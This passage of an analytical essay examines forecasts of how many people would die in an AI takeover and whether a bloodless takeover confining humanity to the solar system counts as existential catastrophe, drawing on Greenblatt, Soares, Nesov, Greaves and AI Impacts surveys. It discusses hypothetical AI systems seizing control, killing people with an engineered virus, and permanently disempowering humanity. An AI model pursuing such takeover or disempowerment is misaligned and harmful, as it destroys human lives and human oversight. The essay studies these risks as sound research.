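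These numbers are subjective estimates, since no one has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, and his own figures have changed a good deal as he thought further, without new experimental evidence. In comments under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to perhaps 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became less optimistic again, and put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at 35% and the chance of something like extinction at 25%. If the 25% also refers to industrial expansion alone, as it seems to, his total for extinction would now be about a third.

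### Where his critics differ

The result depends most on the 85% in Greenblatt's first step, the chance that AI would have any reason to keep people alive. One reader of the Redwood Research post accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at 10–15% at most. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70% to about 10%.

Much of Greenblatt's optimism rests on the possibility that the AI would trade with aliens who cared about human survival. They might offer it something in return for sparing people, either when they met it or through "acausal trade", a bargain between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. He later put the chance that the AI would care enough about people without such a trade at only 35%. With the same 20% discount, that alone would give people less than a 30%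 chance of being spared. Soares agreed that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but thought that most ways of doing this would involve what people ordinarily call death.

Other critics thought Greenblatt was too hopeful about what would happen during the takeover. They argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove all three dangers with an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI were steadily gaining power, killing people early would only provoke resistance. But coup leaders usually need a population to govern and other countries to trade with. An AI with its own factories may need neither, so past coups are limited evidence that an AI takeover would be bloodless.

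One commenter on LessWrong expected a takeover to kill about 89% of humanity on average, because takeovers that kill around half seemed unlikely. The commenter argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. The commenter also doubted that a rogue AI would be rational enough to notice how little it would lose by sparing people, and thought it might kill them even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

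The last point is a serious problem for Christiano and Greenblatt, since a bargain doesn't help if the AI isn't weighing what it would gain and lose. The first is weaker against an AI that already holds all power, which could probably contain a revolt without killing everyone. Part of the gap may come from what the commenter counts as a takeover. The underlying forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The commenter didn't show the calculation, but (29 + 4) / 37 gives 89% if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second. That calculation would leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt's average includes.

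### From a takeover to a headline figure

Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if AIs take over, not the overall risk of extinction from AI, which also depends on how likely a takeover is. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Someone who shared his 35% but thought a takeover had a 95% chance of killing everyone would get 33%.

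For the 9% estimate, the takeover has to happen within ten years, but the last death could come up to 300 years later. Greenblatt imagined most of the deaths occurring within a few years and full extinction perhaps taking much longer.

Greenblatt thinks people should probably act in much the same way whether a takeover would cause extinction 10% or 90% of the time, since in either case they would lose power and most likely a much better future. Christiano likewise considered a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. Soares cared mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

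A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that telling people they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, would be frightening them into agreement. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die.

The expected death toll also affects how much some measures are worth. Greenblatt noted that some might not prevent a takeover in the long run but could reduce the deaths from failed attempts along the way. Those measures are worth much more to someone who expects most people to survive the eventual takeover than to someone who expects it to kill everyone.

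## Whether a takeover that people survive is an existential catastrophe

Suppose that AI systems take over and nobody dies. The AIs spread through the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, but permanently limit people to the solar system. People there are healthier and richer than anyone is today, and the AIs don't mistreat them. Some people would be delighted with this future, while others consider it an existential catastrophe, nearly as great a loss as extinction.

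### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks the world may well be heading for something like this. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AIs that cared even slightly about people would treat them well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to make their lives worse. It could easily provide good government and advanced technology. In the long run, it would need to economise only on matter. People might therefore lack almost all resources but nothing else.

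The loss would eventually affect the people themselves. How much a mind can think depends on how much matter it has, so nobody in the solar system could ever grow into an equal of the AIs in charge. People's small share of matter would be used up long after the stars had burned out, which would limit how long they and their civilisation could last. Nesov also sees no need to hurry, because if AIs gave people that share within 10 years, people might have had far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, before starting an intelligence explosion.

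By Bostrom's definition, permanently losing nearly all of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe. Nesov therefore holds that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. The other 70 to 78 percentage points are futures like the comfortable solar system, which many people wouldn't call doom. His example was Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic, who put his "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview. That figure is unremarkable if Mann meant extinction, but in Bostrom's sense it also implies that people will very probably keep a large share of the galaxies, which Nesov considers an unusual belief.

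Nesov suspects that people sometimes find the vagueness of "doom" convenient. Someone who expects AIs to take almost everything can still defend a low p(doom) in public, and someone who privately puts extinction at only about 50% can announce a very high one. He recommends dropping the word and saying how likely permanent disempowerment is.

### The ordinary meaning of "existential"

When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could stunt its growth. One reader who made this point to Nesov thought that Bostrom had chosen the wrong word, and that most people no longer have Bostrom's meaning in mind, much as they no longer use "meme" the way Richard Dawkins did. Another reader wanted "x-risk" to mean that everyone dies and "doom" to mean a bad future that people might survive.

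Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint but gives two replies. The first is that it is a reason to rename the wider idea, not to abandon it. The second is that the wider idea does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future. The second reply is weaker, because almost any loss ends the existence of something. Greaves keeps the word "existential" for continuity with earlier discussion. Nesov answers that there is already a word for everyone dying, "extinction".

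A definition of existential catastrophe that goes beyond extinction may still exclude the comfortable solar system. *What failure looks like is not an existential risk* (2024) puts the chance that Christiano's two scenarios of lost control lead to an existential event below 0.1%. The post follows Ord in counting extinction, permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse as existential events, and requires the last two to be stable over billions of years. It argues that isolated tribes would survive a failure of technology, that civilisation recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years, and that a permanent dystopia needs AI systems that work well together rather than fail in different directions. A commenter objected that this left out a "lastingly suboptimal society" that people were powerless to change, and the author replied that such a category would include everything wrong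 with the world.

The comfortable solar system isn't extinction, dystopia or collapse, so the 0.1% doesn't cover it. Yet it does seem to fit Ord's one-line definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The post goes by Ord's list of bad futures, which is narrower than the definition it illustrates. (Its author later became less confident about any upper limit, after commenters argued that the AIs in Christiano's scenarios would be more powerful than the post assumed. One of them put the chance of extinction at about 90%.)

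### Comparing the future with the present

A more serious disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. A comfortable life confined to the solar system would be better than life today. One of Nesov's readers described the galaxies as resources "we don't really have or count on now anyway", and thought it absurd to put losing them in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive.

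Some philosophers would agree for a more systematic reason, which is that they think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and not because there would be no people afterwards. By that standard, a takeover in which nobody suffers or dies has none of the features that make extinction bad, though it might still wrong people by taking away their self-government.

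Nesov replies that humanity is the only known intelligent claimant to the galaxies, so the prospect of having them is part of its present situation. Building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can develop technology without human help, would create a rival claimant on Earth. He has a point, since a person who is cheated out of an inheritance has lost something even if their daily life stays the same. But humanity might never have reached the galaxies anyway, because it could destroy itself some other way or decide that travel between galaxies was too expensive. Nesov answers that almost all the other dangers on this timescale are of people's own making, and that a world capable of holding off on AGI could probably deal with those too. That answers the worry about self-destruction, but not the possibility that people would choose not to go.

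Another participant in the discussion proposed two tests, which give opposite results for the comfortable solar system. The first requires the loss of more than 99.999% of humanity's potential, so that an extremely good future doesn't count as a catastrophe merely because it could have been better. If each galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, people would keep one star in 400 billion billion. This is easily a catastrophe if potential is proportional to the number of stars. The second test uses the happiest billion human lives of 2024 as a unit and treats any future worth 1,000 units or less as extremely poor. Ten billion people living to 80, all as happy as that billion, would exceed 1,000 units in about 8,000 years. The solar system could support them for far longer, so by this test there is no catastrophe.

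### What the AIs do with the galaxies

Losing the galaxies to AI might not waste them, though the argument so far has assumed it would. Greaves's point that a successor species may matter as much as humanity applies even more easily when people also survive. Bostrom's definition also refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. One reader told Nesov that AIs would probably look after the galaxies better than people would, so the reader worried about doom but hardly at all about x-risk.

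In a related comment on a forum copy of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He said that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that people don't generally regret that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who can be happy or miserable, whereas nobody knows whether the AIs that spread through the galaxies would feel anything.

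Another argument for optimism is that AIs that spared the solar system couldn't have wholly alien values, so they might do broadly good things elsewhere too. This is weak evidence, because sparing people would take such a tiny share of the AIs' resources that even an AI that cared slightly about people and much more about something worthless would do it. The reader who made the argument guessed that most people who don't call this future "doom" would change their minds if the AIs turned the rest of the universe into paperclips.

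Nesov responds by limiting what counts as humanity's future. It can include minds that were never human, but it excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless humanity has properly understood them and, on reflection, endorses them as a good part of its future. This is stricter than Greaves's impartial standard, which would count the welfare of a joyful AI civilisation even if people never came to endorse it.

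The successor argument also applies to human extinction, which its supporters may not want. If flourishing AIs can make up for the loss of the galaxies, they can make up for the loss of the solar system and of humanity itself, as Greaves accepts. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain why human survival matters in its own right, and can no longer judge a future in which people keep a comfortable solar system by total welfare alone.

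### Greaves's test applied to the comfortable solar system

Greaves's test compares the expected value lost in a takeover with the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that the future now has an expected value of 100 and that extinction would reduce it to 0. Whether a takeover that people survive is an existential catastrophe then depends on the value of the future after the takeover.

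| Value after the takeover | Beliefs that could lead to this number | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value grows with the number of stars, and the AIs create almost nothing of worth | yes | yes |
| 30 | A long human history around one star is worth a good deal, or the AIs do some good elsewhere | yes | no |
| 60 | Such a history is already most of what matters, or the AIs use the galaxies fairly well | no | no |

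Anyone who believes that value is strictly proportional to the number of stars, and that the AIs would create nothing of value, would have to put the first figure far below 1.

The starting value of 100 also depends on a forecast of what people would have done without the takeover. Suppose instead that a future spread across the galaxies is worth 100 and one confined to the solar system is worth 30, whether or not AIs are in charge. If people had a 50% chance of spreading out, the expected value was 65, and a takeover that confines them lowers it by 35, or 54%, which is just enough to count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. If they had only a 20% chance, the expected value was 44 and the takeover lowers it by 14, or 32%, which isn't enough. Two people could therefore put the same value on every possible future and still disagree about whether the takeover counts, because they disagree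 about how likely people were to spread beyond the solar system.

### What surveys measure

In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Nesov describes disempowerment as "on the fence" because some people take it to mean extinction and others a perfectly good future. He adds that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. The few surveys on the subject support him, though most of their respondents are far from typical.

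An informal online poll in December 2025, aimed at people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), asked for the mildest outcome they would still call doom. In one option, AI takes control without bloodshed and gently prevents people from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not consider disempowerment doom.

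One respondent who did count disempowerment without mass death as doom put its chance at 60% if AGI arrives, and the chance of mass death at 15%. That makes a p(doom) of 75%, but someone in the majority, who didn't count such disempowerment as doom, would have said 15% with the same beliefs. The same respondent would have called developing AGI unacceptable only if the chance of doom were at least 80%, since most of that doom would be mild. The median answer to that question was 1%. Only five to seven people answered it, so the median is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks, but the gap illustrates how differently two people can use "doom".

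In a February 2026 survey taken before a summit on existential security, attendees estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their comments suggest they weren't all estimating the same thing. One would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had "a major influence on the future". Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third had in mind a world where humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

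The second of these respondents would count the comfortable solar system scenario as disempowerment, and the first probably would too. The third might not, since people there could still live by their own values. The 25% is therefore the median of estimates for several different outcomes. It also comes from a narrow group, because the organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and those who think the risk is negligible seldom choose that work. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field.

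Academic writing can use these terms just as loosely. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* refers to the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", which makes extinction a form of disempowerment. The summit respondent who put extinction below 10% treated the two as separate outcomes.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questions researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. One question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and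 After a Public Event* (2026). The meaning of these figures depends on how respondents read "severe". Losing four billion galaxies is severe by Nesov's standard, but a respondent comparing the future with life today might not count it.

AI Impacts also asked about the overall value of the future, including the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)". 38% of respondents put that chance at 10% or more. When the wording included disempowerment, the share giving more than 10% was between 41.2% and 51.4%, according to a passage from the study quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the extra risk of disempowerment without extinction, because a permanent tyranny could also be "extremely bad" and so neither wording isolates extinction. In a discussion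 of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 edition*, a commenter suggested that some respondents might think severe disempowerment is good. The commenter then realised that the discussion was about a different pair of questions, but the suggestion fits this pair. Someone who agreed with Barnett could rate disempowerment as likely and extremely bad outcomes as unlikely.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the sample, which is a separate issue. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and those who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. It is therefore unlikely that the result came from worried researchers volunteering in greater numbers. A self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard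 answered almost the same question with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace writes that the questions have stayed almost entirely the same every year, so the newer answers presumably also combine extinction and disempowerment.

The December 2025 poll asked separately about mass loss of life and disempowerment without it, and the median answer was 15% for each. But mass loss of life isn't extinction, and at most seven people answered the second question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and skilled forecasters debated their estimates, asked specifically about extinction from AI. The middle 90% of answers for the period up to 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered zero. To get a comparable estimate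 of permanent disempowerment without extinction, the question would have to specify whether that includes a future in which people are left with a comfortable life in the solar system.
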